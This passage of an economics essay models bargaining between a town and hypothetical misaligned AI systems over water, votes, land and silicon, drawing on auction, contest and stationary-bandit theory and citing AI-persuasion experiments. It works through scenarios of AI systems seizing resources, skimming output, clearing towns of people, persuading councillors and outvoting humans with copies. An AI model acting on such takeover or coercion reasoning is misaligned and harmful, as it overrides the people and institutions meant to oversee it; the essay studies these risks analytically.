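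A buyer also has to be able to keep what it buys. When the factoring system desalinates seawater, it leaves the reservoir to the winner of the auction. But suppose K is instead the cost of seizing the reservoir, which the factoring system could do at any moment for $30 million. Once the coral system's bid passed $30 million, the factoring system would stop bidding and seize the water, and the town would get nothing. The council would do better to sell to the factoring system for less than $30 million, at a price set by bargaining. The coral system's willingness to pay $50 million wouldn't help the town unless the coral system could also defend the reservoir.

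Things that people have yet to make are harder to seize than things that already exist, such as the water in a reservoir. Thompson points out that even an extremely powerful AI can't steal zinc that nobody has produced, so it may have to pay in advance.

### When the systems need it only once

Part of the payment for a permit may come later. The coral system might promise to build a hospital after it has the water. If it will never need anything from the town again, it loses nothing by breaking the promise, and the town gets only what the coral system handed over before the council signed.

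Suppose instead the council sells the overflow one year at a time, and all the original figures are a tenth as large. The coral system gets the water for about $3 million a year, payable at the end of the year, and saves $2 million compared with desalinating for $5 million. If it refuses to pay, it keeps $3 million now, but the council sells to the factoring system from then on, and the coral system loses its $2 million saving every year. With a discount factor of 0.9, those lost savings are worth $2 million × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = $18 million, so the coral system pays. At 0.5 they are worth only $2 million, so it refuses. It pays if its discount factor is above 0.6.

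A repeated need helps the town less if a system can meet it permanently. Suppose the factoring system could build a desalination plant for $30 million that would run forever at no further cost. At a discount factor of 0.9, it would pay the town up to $3 million a year instead. At 0.99, the limit drops to $300,000 because the system gives more weight to later payments. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient because it can be backed up and has no natural lifespan. Such a system would be more likely to keep its promises to the town, but it would pay less each year if it had a permanent alternative.

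### Bidding for the water and fighting over it

AI systems can also compete in what economists call a contest, in which rivals spend resources to improve their chances of winning a prize and the losers don't get their spending back. In the standard model, by the economist Gordon Tullock, if the factoring system spends G₁ and the coral system spends G₂, the factoring system wins with probability G₁/(G₁ + G₂).

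Suppose desalination is impossible and winning the reservoir is worth V to each system. When both are spending G, another dollar raises a system's chance of winning by 1/(4G), for an expected gain of V/(4G). Each system spends more until that gain falls to one dollar, which happens at G = V/4, so together they spend V/2. If V is $100 million, they spend $50 million on drones, sabotage and defences, and none of that money need reach the town. An auction between the same two systems would bring the town $100 million.

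Corchón's *The theory of contests* also gives a formula for the outcome when rivals value the prize differently. The table applies it to a reservoir worth $100 million to the factoring system and $80 million to the coral system, still without desalination. It shows average results in millions of dollars, assuming the fight does no damage to the reservoir.

| | Auction | Fight |
|---|---|---|
| The town receives | 80 | 0 |
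| Spent on fighting | 0 | 44.4 |
| Factoring system's gain | 20 | 30.9 |
| Coral system's gain | 0 | 15.8 |

Both systems do better by fighting than by bidding, even though the fight wastes $44.4 million. In the auction they would pay the town a total of $80 million, much more than they would spend on fighting. So the council may be disappointed if it expects them to bid because bidding is less wasteful. They will bid only if fighting can't get them the water or would cost them much more than in this example.

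More rivals would use up more of the prize's value. When all rivals value the prize equally and each dollar counts as in Tullock's formula, four rivals together spend three-quarters of its value and ten spend nine-tenths. Spending also rises when a small advantage is more likely to decide the result, as when each system's chance of winning depends on the square of its spending. *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) shows that in contests at least this decisive, equal rivals use up the prize's entire value. They then gain no more from fighting than from bidding against each other, and the town still receives nothing from a fight.

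People don't always spend what the formula predicts. Dickson, MacKenzie and Sekeris (2022) note in *Rent Dissipation in Simple Tullock Contests* that people in experiments often spend more than the prize is worth, while lobbyists often spend very little on policies worth a great deal. They show that both can happen if each extra dollar of winnings matters less to the contestants than the one before. A system that always has another number to factor may not value extra water less as it gets more, in which case Tullock's simpler formula could fit the system better than it fits people.

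The European powers agreed not to bid against each other for land, but they also fought over it. Marshall describes a long and bloody war between France and Britain over territory that included the Ohio country. The treaty that ended it in 1763 drew a boundary along the Mississippi, although Native nations occupied much of the land that changed hands. The two governments thus divided between themselves the right to deal with the inhabitants.

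Spending in a contest sometimes goes to the people who decide the result. Corchón describes a dispute in Spain, from the Middle Ages onwards, between migrant shepherds and farmers over rights of way and pasture. The shepherds' syndicate, La Mesta, paid the crown large quantities of gold, and the crown regularly sided with the shepherds. If the factoring system and the coral system compete for the council's favour, their spending could likewise go to the councillors, while the rest of the town gets very little.

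The council could avoid this by deciding what kind of spending counts. It could announce that it will award the permit based on how much each system has spent on public hospitals. Suppose the water is worth $100 million to both systems. If the council's choice follows Tullock's formula, each system spends $25 million and the town gets $50 million worth of hospitals, half paid for by the losing system. If the council always picks the bigger spender, the two together spend $100 million on average, as much as an open auction would bring in. In both cases the systems build hospitals rather than drones because they can't get the water without the council.

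## Money, legitimacy and access rights put to the test

The council's water permit is an unusually good thing to sell, because two AI systems need water every year and only the council can sign the permit. Most people have nothing comparable to sell, but they could offer an AI system money, legitimacy, or access to their land, power lines and accounts. The system might stop needing each of these at a different time.

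### Following a dollar round the circuit

An AI system can use people's dollars only if someone who has chips, land or electricity will accept them in turn.

*Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy* (Korinek, 2018) describes an economy in which humans and machines alike supply labour and use up goods to maintain themselves and multiply. Total output is Y = F(AₕLₕ, AₘLₘ, T), where Lₕ and Lₘ are human and machine labour, Aₕ and Aₘ are the productivity of each, and T is a resource in fixed supply, such as land or energy. Whatever the humans don't use goes to the machines. In a market, each side's share depends on what it owns and what it supplies, so people whose labour no longer sells have to live on what they own.

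Suppose the town's households spend $10 million a year on medical care from the factoring system. They can afford it because the system pays them the same amount, $6 million in wages for mending its pumps and $4 million in rent for the land under its computers. The payments cancel out, so the households are in effect trading their labour and the use of their land for medical care.

Then the factoring system builds a machine that mends pumps. The households lose their wages but keep buying care by drawing on their savings. The system now takes in $6 million a year more than it pays the town, and it has to find someone else who will accept those extra dollars. The coral system might take them in exchange for concrete, but only if it can spend them in turn. If people have nothing left to sell except the use of their land, the extra dollars mostly push up rents. Once the rent has risen from $4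 million to $10 million, the town takes in as many dollars as before. But if the price of care has risen in the same proportion, those dollars buy only 40 percent as much care.

A tax could also keep the dollars moving. If the government taxes the factoring system $6 million a year and gives the money to the households, the system needs dollars even though people make nothing it would buy. Korinek lists a regular subsistence income for humans among the possible policies. The system then supplies $6 million worth of care and gets back only the money it paid in tax. It continues because the government can punish it for not paying, so the town relies on the government's strength and not on its own value as a customer.

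Dollars are also easy to replace. The reservoir's water has few substitutes nearby, but a dollar from the town is worth the same as a dollar from the coral system. AI systems that traded mainly with one another could even pay each other in hours of computing time instead of dollars. People can withhold their money as long as no system can break into their bank accounts, but this hurts a seller only if it has trouble earning money elsewhere.

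### Income and savings

A household with a steady income can keep buying indefinitely, but savings run out unless they earn a return. That prospect can affect a seller's behavior long before the money is gone.

Suppose the coral system makes $1 million a year from its business with the town. The town has also paid it in advance to run a clinic, and the system could make a one-time gain of $3 million by closing the clinic and keeping the money. If it does, the town will never buy from it again. At a discount factor of 0.9, making $1 million a year forever, starting next year, is worth $1 million × 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = $9 million, so the system keeps the clinic open.

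If the town is living on savings that will last N more years, its business is worth only 9 × (1 − 0.9ᴺ) million dollars. That is $5.9 million with ten years left, $3.1 million with four and $2.4 million with three. The coral system therefore closes the clinic when the town has three years of savings left. A town that expected this would stop paying in advance, and would have to do without anything that takes years to deliver.

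Savings last longer if people hold them as assets that earn a return, such as shares in a power station or the land under the factoring system's computers. Renting out that land for $4 million a year gives the town an income for as long as the system needs the land and respects the lease. If the town sells the land for $40 million and spends $8 million a year, the money lasts five years. Korinek's policy options also include a "human reservation", which gives people restricted property rights. One useful restriction would let people rent out such land but never sell it. The town receives the rent as money, but it can charge rent only because it can withhold the land, which is an access right.

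### What recognition is worth

An AI system that doesn't care what people think of it could still save money if they think well of it. Suppose the factoring system has started to run the reservoir. If the townspeople see it as an intruder, they cut its cables and help the coral system's drones, and guarding the site costs $5 million a year. If they see it as the rightful operator, the police protect the site and guarding it costs $1 million. Legitimacy is then worth up to $4 million a year to the system. If better drones cut the cost of guarding the site against a hostile town to $1.5 million, legitimacy is worth only $500,000 a year.

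The value of the council's approval also depends on the people who act on it, such as judges, police officers, bank staff and power grid engineers. If machines take over those jobs and the AI systems settle their disputes between themselves, neither system has a reason to pay for that approval.

Legal personhood, the standing to own property, make contracts and sue, is a form of legitimacy that an AI system could use every day. Without it, the factoring system would need a human owner or a company to hold the permit on its behalf. Having a cooperative person do this may work nearly as well as having legal personhood. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which AI systems first govern through politicians who all but promise to rubber-stamp their advice. Later, some countries let AI systems hold office, and robots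 with legal rights become most of the world's consumers. Humans end up as a minority of the electorate and can't stop machines from covering farmland with solar panels. The paper presents this as a possibility to avoid, not as a forecast.

Some grants of legitimacy are very hard to take back. Suppose the town has 30,000 voters and gives every copy of the factoring system a vote. The system can then run 31,000 copies, outvote the humans and block any repeal of the law. If the town gives the system only the right to own property and go to court, voters can still revoke that right at the next election, provided judges and police carry out the decision.

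A vote also differs from a reservoir because each person has little to sell. One vote in 30,000 almost never decides an election, so neither system would offer much for it. Together, the voters could demand a hospital. But a system needs only 15,001 of them to win, and it may reward those supporters with land or services that it takes from the other 14,999.

### Persuading voters instead of paying them

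Providing a hospital is one way to win an election, but talking to voters may cost less. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments, with 18,978 conversations, that compared AI systems with human persuaders. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 before and after a text conversation with an AI or a human who argued for it. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

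The AI systems moved people 8.2 points further than randomly chosen members of the public did. They beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 4.6 points. The debaters had chosen the topics, prepared for about eight hours each and earned bonuses for doing well.

The AI systems seem to have won by writing more. Their replies averaged 294 words, while the debaters' averaged 54. When the researchers limited an AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against the AI that beat them. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did, so a system competing for votes might gain little from being accurate.

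In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who had talked to an AI gave 21.3 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to professional fundraisers gave 6.6 pence more. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) also found sizeable effects on people's actions, not only on their stated beliefs.

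These effects had mostly faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI systems' effect on attitudes had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was too small to detect. After about four and a half months, neither AI systems nor fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

An AI system might try to avoid this problem by slipping its arguments into everyday conversations over a long period. To test this, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single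 openly persuasive conversation.

The covert arguments shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The single open conversation shifted them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users to sit through an argument. Years of daily use could have a larger effect than eight weeks on one policy, but the result is evidence against the idea that an AI system can easily change people's minds without their noticing.

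Suppose the coral system is 3,000 votes short in the town. If an open conversation just before the vote wins over 21 in every 100 voters, as in that experiment, the system needs to talk to about 14,300 people, nearly half the electorate. Paying each of them $20 for their time would cost about $286,000, far less than a hospital. But if the conversations happen months earlier and the effect fades as fast as Hackenburg and colleagues found, only about 3 in 100 will still hold the new view on polling day. The coral system would then gain only about 900 votes, even if it talked to everyone.

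A system will not pay more for votes than it would cost to persuade people, just as it will not pay more for water than desalination would cost. Persuasion may cost little when a vote is close and people are willing to talk. It costs much more when the system needs lasting support, because it has to keep persuading people or keep giving them reasons to be satisfied.

So far, AI persuasion has had modest results outside experiments. In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that if campaigns and intelligence agencies had superhuman persuasion, it should be visible by now, and finds no evidence of it. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that their participants spent a median of 14 minutes on each conversation, which few people would do without payment.

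But an AI system may not need to persuade the whole electorate. If nine councillors decide on the water permit, it needs to persuade only five, and they may already consult it every day about their work. Knowing the subject would protect them only a little. In Hackenburg and colleagues' data, AI systems outperformed human persuaders by 7.0 points among people who knew less about the issue and by 5.4 points among those who knew more.

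Rival systems would also differ in how persuasive they are. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models from four companies on 19,145 people. The models did better than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok was the least. If the factoring system were more persuasive than the coral system, it could win the town's approval while offering a worse hospital.

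### Permission to build

Whatever its goals, an AI system needs electricity and a site for its computers, and in many places people can still refuse to provide either. On 3 November 2026, American voters decided 41 local measures on data centres, the large buildings that house such computers. They chose bans or other restrictions in every contest but one, according to Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*, counts thirteen states with such votes.

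Data centre companies have human owners, unlike the two systems near the town, but they still had to ask for permission. Voters worried about electricity, water, noise and land use. Betz (2026), in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, adds that they wanted local control.

Ruddock reports that a network of groups linked to Leading the Future, a campaign fund with donors from the AI industry, spent millions of dollars on races around the country with little success. Several of the Ohio bans passed with more than 70 percent of the vote.

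When one town refuses, a company loses only the difference between that site and the next best one. Ohio already has more than 200 working data centres, and a company that can't build in the village of Granville can look in the next county. If dozens of towns refuse at once, the best site left is worse, and the remaining towns can ask for more. An AI system willing to pay more could also build in a desert or at sea and generate its own power, which limits what any town can ask.

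The measures also leave voters with different things to bargain with. Granville, Piqua and three other Ohio communities banned data centres outright, so companies have no reason to make them an offer unless the voters look likely to change their minds. Four others banned only those that use more than 25 megawatts of power. A Wisconsin measure requires voters to approve any development that costs more than $450 million. A company has to win them over for each large project, so voters can hold out for lower bills or a new school.

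People may keep some power over a data centre after it opens, since it needs electricity every day. A town's best chance to bargain is over the building permit, before construction starts, but a regulator can change the terms of the electricity supply year after year. In Georgia, Democrats who campaigned on high utility bills won control of the Public Service Commission, which regulates the state's electricity companies.

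All this depends on builders obeying the law, because a ban would not stop an AI system that can build on the edge of Granville and defend the site.

### Permission to use an account

Personal agents, AI systems that run errands for one person, need permission on a smaller scale. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes Dots, the company's always-on agents, which work across the apps a user chooses to connect. A dot might notice that a shop has cut the price of a television the user bought a few weeks ago. It can then start a refund request once the user approves, according to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. Ortiz's *Dots opens up* (2026) reports that Dots can sign in to websites through a password manager, and that users can watch, stop or redirect the agents' tasks.

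TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched Dots to compete with Meta's agent, Muse. On 2 December, OpenAI added Dots to its cheaper Plus subscription at no extra charge. The companies are thus already competing for permission to act on people's behalf. An AI system with its own goals might want the same permission so that it could use someone's account to order machine parts, rent computers or sign up for services that accept only human customers.

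A court case has made the user's permission more important. Amazon had obtained an order that stopped a shopping agent made by the AI company Perplexity from buying things on Amazon's site for its users. In August 2026 a US appeals court lifted the order, finding that Amazon was unlikely to win its claim under computer hacking laws (Law360, *9th Circ. Vacates Amazon's Block On Perplexity AI Bot*). The court regarded the user, not Perplexity, as the one who accesses the site (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). The court left the ruling in place in September.

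The ruling covers only a temporary order and one kind of claim, so Amazon may still find other ways to keep agents out. But under the court's reasoning, an agent needs the customer's permission to shop on the site more than it needs Amazon's. This helps customers who want to choose between agents. It also means one fewer party can refuse an agent, since a customer it has persuaded can let it in over Amazon's objections.

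AI agents have little reason to bid against each other for access to a person's accounts, because the person can usually give it to several agents at once. If a user connects the same email account to both Dots and Muse, neither has to outbid the other. They would have more to compete for if the user offered an exclusive right, such as doing all the household's shopping.

AI systems might also stop needing people's accounts. If shops and banks start dealing with AI systems directly, or the law lets them hold accounts in their own names, a person's login will be worth very little. Selling an AI system legal personhood could therefore lower the price people get for access to their accounts.

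### Permanent and revocable grants

An access right can be sold only once if the buyer gets it permanently. In each yearly auction of the reservoir's overflow, the coral system paid about $3 million and saved $2 million compared with desalinating. A council that sold the same right permanently might get $30 million at once, which equals the value of receiving $3 million every year, starting now, at a discount factor of 0.9.

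The two deals bring in equal amounts, but only the yearly one gives the coral system something to lose. If the council refuses to renew, the coral system loses future savings worth $18 million to it. The town can therefore deter any misconduct that would gain the system less than that, such as dumping waste in the bay. After a permanent sale, the coral system keeps the water whatever it does, so the town loses this leverage. The town gets nothing extra for giving it up, because the losing bidder sets the price and would pay only for the water.

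After a permanent sale, the town can no longer punish a broken promise, so it should collect the whole payment in advance. It then has to find something safe to do with a large sum of money.

Users of AI agents face a similar choice each time an agent asks to do something. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* describes an "Allow once" button and, for some personal accounts, an "Always allow" button that lets ChatGPT carry out supported actions without asking again. People who choose "Always allow" can withdraw the permission later, but they have to remember to, and the agent no longer has to give them a reason to agree each time. Changing the setting does not revoke access the user has already granted to the account, so the user has to disconnect the account to end that access.

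Users may not be able to take back everything they have given an agent. An agent can no longer send emails once a user revokes its permission, but if it has read ten years of emails, it may keep what it learned. OpenAI's controls for memory and data retention are separate from its app permissions, so users have to manage both.

A buyer may bid less for a revocable grant. Suppose the coral system has to build a $20 million pipeline before it can use the overflow. With a one-year permit, the council could wait until the pipeline was finished and then demand a much higher price. A system that expects this will offer less or refuse to build. The council could instead offer a ten-year permit at a fixed price and agree to cancel it early only if the system breaks listed terms. This would give the coral system time to recover its costs while still letting the town punish misconduct.

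Selling permanently makes more sense if the right is about to lose much of its value. Suppose that in three years a new filter will cut the factoring system's top bid from $3 million a year to $500,000. In today's money, yearly sales would then bring the town $3 million, $2.7 million and $2.43 million in the first three years and $3.65 million from all later years, or about $11.8 million in total. A permanent sale now for $30 million would be much better, as long as the systems don't know about the filter. But the factoring system is developing the filter, so it is far more likely to know than the council. Once both systems know, neither has a reason to pay the old price.

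A formally revocable grant may also become permanent in practice if the town comes to depend on the buyer for something like electricity and has no other supplier ready.

### Which goods are likely to stay scarce

If AI systems can ignore human courts, police and utility workers altogether, money, legitimacy and access rights will all lose most of their value at once. If human institutions keep some of their power for a while, access rights will probably stay scarce the longest. Whether money or legitimacy would stay scarce longer is less certain, because it depends on how well persuasion works outside experiments and how much people still own.

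| Good | Likely to stay scarce | Reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Access rights | Longest | Nobody can copy a reservoir or a site with a good power supply, and a yearly permit keeps coming up for renewal. Accounts will probably lose their value sooner than land, water and power. |
| Legitimacy | Until machines replace most officials, judges and police | Persuasion fades within months, so an AI system has to keep winning people over. Giving AI systems the vote could end this scarcity in one step. |
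| Money | Shortest | AI systems can earn dollars from one another or stop using them. People without wages will get most of their money by renting out access rights. |

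## When humans can leave an AI ruler but cannot punish it

If AI systems can ignore human courts and police, a town's permits lose most of their value, but its people may still be able to leave. Thompson examines how much the ability to leave would protect them, using four games between humans and a misaligned superintelligence that wants something humans produce. In the first game, humans can punish theft. The later games remove that power, then the chance to flee, and finally the AI's expectation of dealing with the same people again.

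Suppose that the townspeople refine $100 million worth of silicon a year, and that both AI systems want it for chips.

### Punishment

Humans in Thompson's first game punish a theft only when doing so costs them less than the theft. If the town has to spend $4 million to recover stolen silicon and cut off the factoring system's power, it will punish a $10 million theft but not a $3 million one. Thompson accepts this because societies also tolerate some crime when stopping all of it would cost too much. But the factoring system could steal $3 million again and again. The game is played only once, so it leaves out the possibility that a town might punish a small theft at a loss to discourage the next one.

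### Flight to a rival

Now suppose that no human government can hurt either system. The factoring system rules the town, the coral system rules the next valley, and neither can take anything from the other's territory. Each year the factoring system can buy the silicon, take all of it, or skim, taking part of it but leaving enough that people prefer to stay. If it ever takes all of it, everyone who can leave moves to the next valley for good. Thompson compares this to Charles Tiebout's 1956 theory, in which residents choose between towns by comparing their taxes and services.

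Let S be what the system gets in the year it takes everything, T what it gets each year by skimming, and s what it gets each year from whatever remains after people have fled. With a discount factor of δ, skimming forever is worth T/(1 − δ). Taking everything is worth S now plus s in every later year, or S + δs/(1 − δ). Skimming is at least as good if

T/(1 − δ) ≥ S + δs/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives

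δ ≥ (S − T)/(S − s).

The numerator is what the system gives up this year by skimming, and the denominator is how much its takings drop once people have left.

If S is $100 million, T is $40 million and s is $20 million, the system skims when its discount factor is at least 60/80 = 0.75. At 0.8, skimming is worth 40/0.2 = $200 million and taking everything is worth 100 + 20 × 0.8/0.2 = $180 million, so it skims. At 0.7, skimming is worth about $133 million and taking everything about $147 million, so it takes everything.

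Thompson calls this a "market for theft". The factoring system never buys anything because, by assumption, it gains less from buying than from any other choice, including robbing the few people who remain after the rest have fled. Even if it could gain $10 million by buying all the silicon for goods worth $90 million, it would skim instead. The townspeople would then keep $60 million worth of their silicon and get nothing for the rest.

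The coral system's presence has cut their loss from $100 million to $40 million, but it has transferred no surplus to them. Even if rivalry ended the skimming, they would only keep what they had made themselves. They can choose the system that takes less from them, but unlike a shopper choosing between two shops, they get nothing in return for what it takes.

Real rivals might do more for humans. Tiebout's towns attract residents with services as well as low taxes, and the coral system might build a hospital to attract newcomers if their silicon were worth more to it than the hospital cost. Thompson's rulers can't make such offers, so the model isn't evidence for or against this kind of competition.

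### Whether people could leave, and for what

Leeson (2007) points out in *Trading with Bandits* that refusing to deal with a violent party works if the weaker side can move and the stronger side can't. An AI system may be at least as mobile as the people it rules. It can run its software in distant data centres and send drones after anyone who leaves, so refugees would depend on the rival system they fled to to keep the drones out.

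People also can't take everything with them. Suppose half the town's silicon output depends on the reservoir and a power station, and machines can run both. After everyone flees, the factoring system still gets $50 million a year, more than the $40 million it got by skimming. The condition now requires a discount factor of 60/50 = 1.2, which is impossible, so the system takes everything however patient it is. Land and water may bring in the most money while the town can enforce its permits, but once it can't, being able to leave protects the people who live off them least.

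Thompson also assumes that the rival takes less than everything, but doesn't derive this from the rival's interests. A footnote gives possible reasons, such as the rival being more benevolent or having less use for zinc, the metal in Thompson's example. But a ruler with little use for what people produce also has little reason to let them in.

Suppose the coral system would take $30 million a year from the newcomers, and moving would cost them the equivalent of $10 million a year. The factoring system can then take up to about $40 million a year without driving them out. If the coral system rules a similar town, it can now take up to $50 million there, because its people would also have to pay to move. The factoring system can respond by taking $60 million, and so on.

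Rulers who want more subjects could reverse this. If each is taking $40 million from its own people, the coral system could cut its demand to just under $30 million per group, attract the factoring system's people and collect nearly $60 million in total. Whether skimming rises or falls therefore depends on whether the rulers have room for more people, want them, and have not agreed to charge the same amount or send refugees back.

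### One ruler with a lasting stake

Even if nobody can leave, the factoring system still has a reason to hold back, because people who expect to lose everything stop producing much. Thompson gets the same condition as before, except that s is now low because people have given up rather than fled. With the same numbers, the threshold is still 0.75.

The argument comes from the economist Mancur Olson's *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993). In China in the 1920s, the warlord Feng Yu-hsiang taxed his territory heavily but also fought the bandits who raided it, and most people there seem to have preferred him to the bandits. Olson explains that a "stationary bandit" who expects to tax the same people next year wants them to have something left to tax, and may even pay for roads and public order.

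Olson's reasoning also shows how little such a ruler would provide. If the factoring system takes 40 percent of whatever the town produces, it gains 40 cents from each extra dollar of output, so it spends money on the town only while each dollar spent raises output by at least $2.50. It would not spend $10 million on a drainage system that raised output by $20 million, because its share would be only $8 million. It would also gain nothing from providing medical care to people too old to work. Thompson concedes that the same model describes slavery, in which a patient owner would provide food, health care and education to the extent that they raised output.

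Thompson suggests that a ruler might limit itself, for example with a fixed tax schedule, so that people would invest more. Olson is more doubtful about such promises, since no court can hold an absolute ruler to them. He finds no example in history of a long line of absolute rulers who consistently respected property and contracts.

Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006) also objects that Stalin and Mao were stationary bandits but did not behave like profit-maximisers. The factoring system might calculate more consistently than they did, but its goal is to factor numbers, and taxing the town is only one way to get the resources for that.

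Rivalry can also make a ruler worse. Olson's roving bandits take everything because whatever they leave will go to someone else. Suppose the factoring system's discount factor is 0.9, but each year there is a 20 percent chance that the coral system will conquer the town. The factoring system's effective discount factor is then 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, which is below the 0.75 threshold, so it takes everything now. It would also take everything if it expected to stop needing the town's silicon. The option of leaving for a rival therefore protects people only if the rival can take them in without threatening to conquer the place where they live now.

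Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, and warns that designing AI systems to be short-sighted may backfire. Some safety researchers favour short-sighted systems because they would have less reason to plan a takeover years in advance, but in this model they would also have less reason to leave people anything.

### Payment before production

In Thompson's last game, the AI meets the humans only once, perhaps because many AIs have weak claims to the same town. The AI would steal any silicon already in a warehouse, so the townspeople refine only what they need themselves and offer to refine more if the AI pays in advance.

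Suppose the factoring system gains $30 million from such a deal when the silicon arrives, but could gain $24 million immediately by using its resources elsewhere. It pays in advance if its discount factor over the wait is at least 24/30 = 0.8, and otherwise ignores the town.

In this game a patient AI gives humans their best possible payoff, which they never get from the single ruler, although Thompson says that humans do worse in each successive game. They do better because they can decide how much to produce, whereas an AI that could force them to work would have no need to reward them.

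The town also has to keep its promise. Thompson argues that it will, because otherwise the AI would seize what little it has. But in the model, the town benefits equally from the advance whether or not it does the work. If refining the silicon takes $20 million worth of labour and the AI could seize only $5 million worth of goods, the town would do better to keep the advance and refine nothing, so an AI that expected this wouldn't pay it.

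Thompson takes the idea from Leeson, who used reports by about 20 European travellers to west central Africa in the second half of the nineteenth century. Armed caravans came inland for ivory, rubber and beeswax, and could often have robbed the villages they visited. Villagers kept small stocks and gathered more only after the traders had paid in cloth, alcohol or tobacco. The traders then waited months or years for delivery, so they had a reason to keep the villagers alive and protect them from other caravans.

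Credit didn't protect things that already existed. Leeson finds that travellers rarely mentioned these arrangements in the first half of the century, when traders mainly wanted slaves. When one chief couldn't repay a trader, the trader took ten men and ten goats. Similarly, an AI can't steal silicon that nobody has refined, but it can seize the refinery, the land and the people.

Leeson reasons that a caravan with a local monopoly could have paid villagers barely more than they needed to survive. But one traveller complained that villagers who traded constantly with the coast had so much cloth that they either refused to sell or asked more than he could afford. Of the evidence behind Thompson's model, this comes closest to rivals serving customers, although these traders wanted goods they couldn't simply seize.

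### Whether human output is worth having

All these games assume that the AI wants what people produce. Thompson defends this assumption with the theory of comparative advantage, which says that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. A superintelligence might refine silicon more efficiently than people but have more valuable uses for its computing power, so it could gain by leaving the refining to them.

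In an example from *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI*, a person needs 10,000 joules to make either a hamburger or a cat video, while an AI needs 5 joules for a hamburger and 20 for a video. If the person trades a video for two hamburgers, the person uses 10,000 joules to get them instead of 20,000, and the AI uses 10 joules to get the video instead of 20.

But the AI could do much better by taking the person's 10,000 joules and making 500 videos, instead of getting one from the person. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that the theory compares trading with being left alone, not with the stronger party taking what the weaker one has. Horses had never been free to refuse, so they couldn't trade on new terms when cars arrived.

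In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky applies this reply to the whole planet. The Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's light, but he argues that an AI collecting sunlight would have no more reason to spare that light than a billionaire has to give a stranger $77. For the AI to have a reason, people would have to use the light to produce more of what the AI values than it could produce itself.

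Suppose the factoring system could spend $300 million to clear the town and fill it with machines that earn $70 million a year, starting the next year. It would first take the townspeople's silicon, worth $100 million. The table uses the earlier figures to compare this with the other choices, showing total present and future gains in millions of dollars.

| Discount factor | Take everything | Skim | Clear the town |
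|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 147 | 133 | −37 |
| 0.8 | 180 | 200 | 80 |
| 0.9 | 280 | 400 | 430 |

The system takes everything when its patience is 0.7, skims at 0.8 and clears the town at 0.9. Clearing the town is an investment, and a more patient system gives more weight to later returns. Thompson concludes that the worst outcome can occur only if humans can neither credibly punish the AI nor leave, and the AI is short-sighted. This example shows that a patient AI can also be dangerous if the land is worth more to it without people.

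A similar disagreement arose under Lermen's *Comparative advantage and AI*, a post arguing that comparative advantage is not a reason to expect safety. One commenter argued that a stronger party does not always gain by wiping out a weaker one. If mosquitoes could keep a bargain, supplying them with stored blood would take fewer resources than eradicating them. Another replied that an AI would need to spend resources on killing people only once but could use the freed land and energy forever. By that argument, the more patient the AI is, the less the resources needed to clear the town matter.

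Even if an AI leaves some work to people, it may pay them very little. *On comparative advantage and AGI* stresses that the theory of comparative advantage is about who should do which task, not what anyone earns. If more AI workers are cheap to make, human wages can fall below what people need to live on. Barnett (2025) also considers this possible in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*. A ruler can't take a surplus from people who produce less than they need to survive. Olson notes that hunter-gatherers had little reason to keep slaves, because captives didn't produce enough beyond their own needs to be worth guarding.

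In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (Noahpinion), the economist Noah Smith argues that comparative advantage would protect human jobs, and people could still earn good wages, if something limited AI without limiting people. That limit could be a shortage of computing power or restrictions on the land and energy that data centres may use. A chip shortage could help the townspeople while it lasted, but legal restrictions on land and energy would not, because these AI systems don't obey human law.

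*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) suggests that people may remain useful for checking AI systems' work, since unchecked work can create liability. But a system that no court can reach faces no liability, though it might still have reason to catch its own mistakes.

### An AI that wants nothing people make

In his conclusion, Thompson briefly considers an AI that has no use for human resources but still harms people as a side effect, for example by polluting. Following the economist Ronald Coase, he suggests that people could pay it to do less harm, and that the worse the harm is, the more reason they have to find a way to pay.

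Suppose dust from the coral system's concrete works causes $20 million worth of illness a year, and filters would cost the system $2 million. The town would gladly pay for the filters, but it has to offer something the coral system can use. If the town owns and makes nothing of use to the system, it can't pay, however much illness the dust causes. If the town has something to offer, the coral system may learn that it can earn more by threatening to produce dust.

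## Whether the rivals would bid or agree on terms

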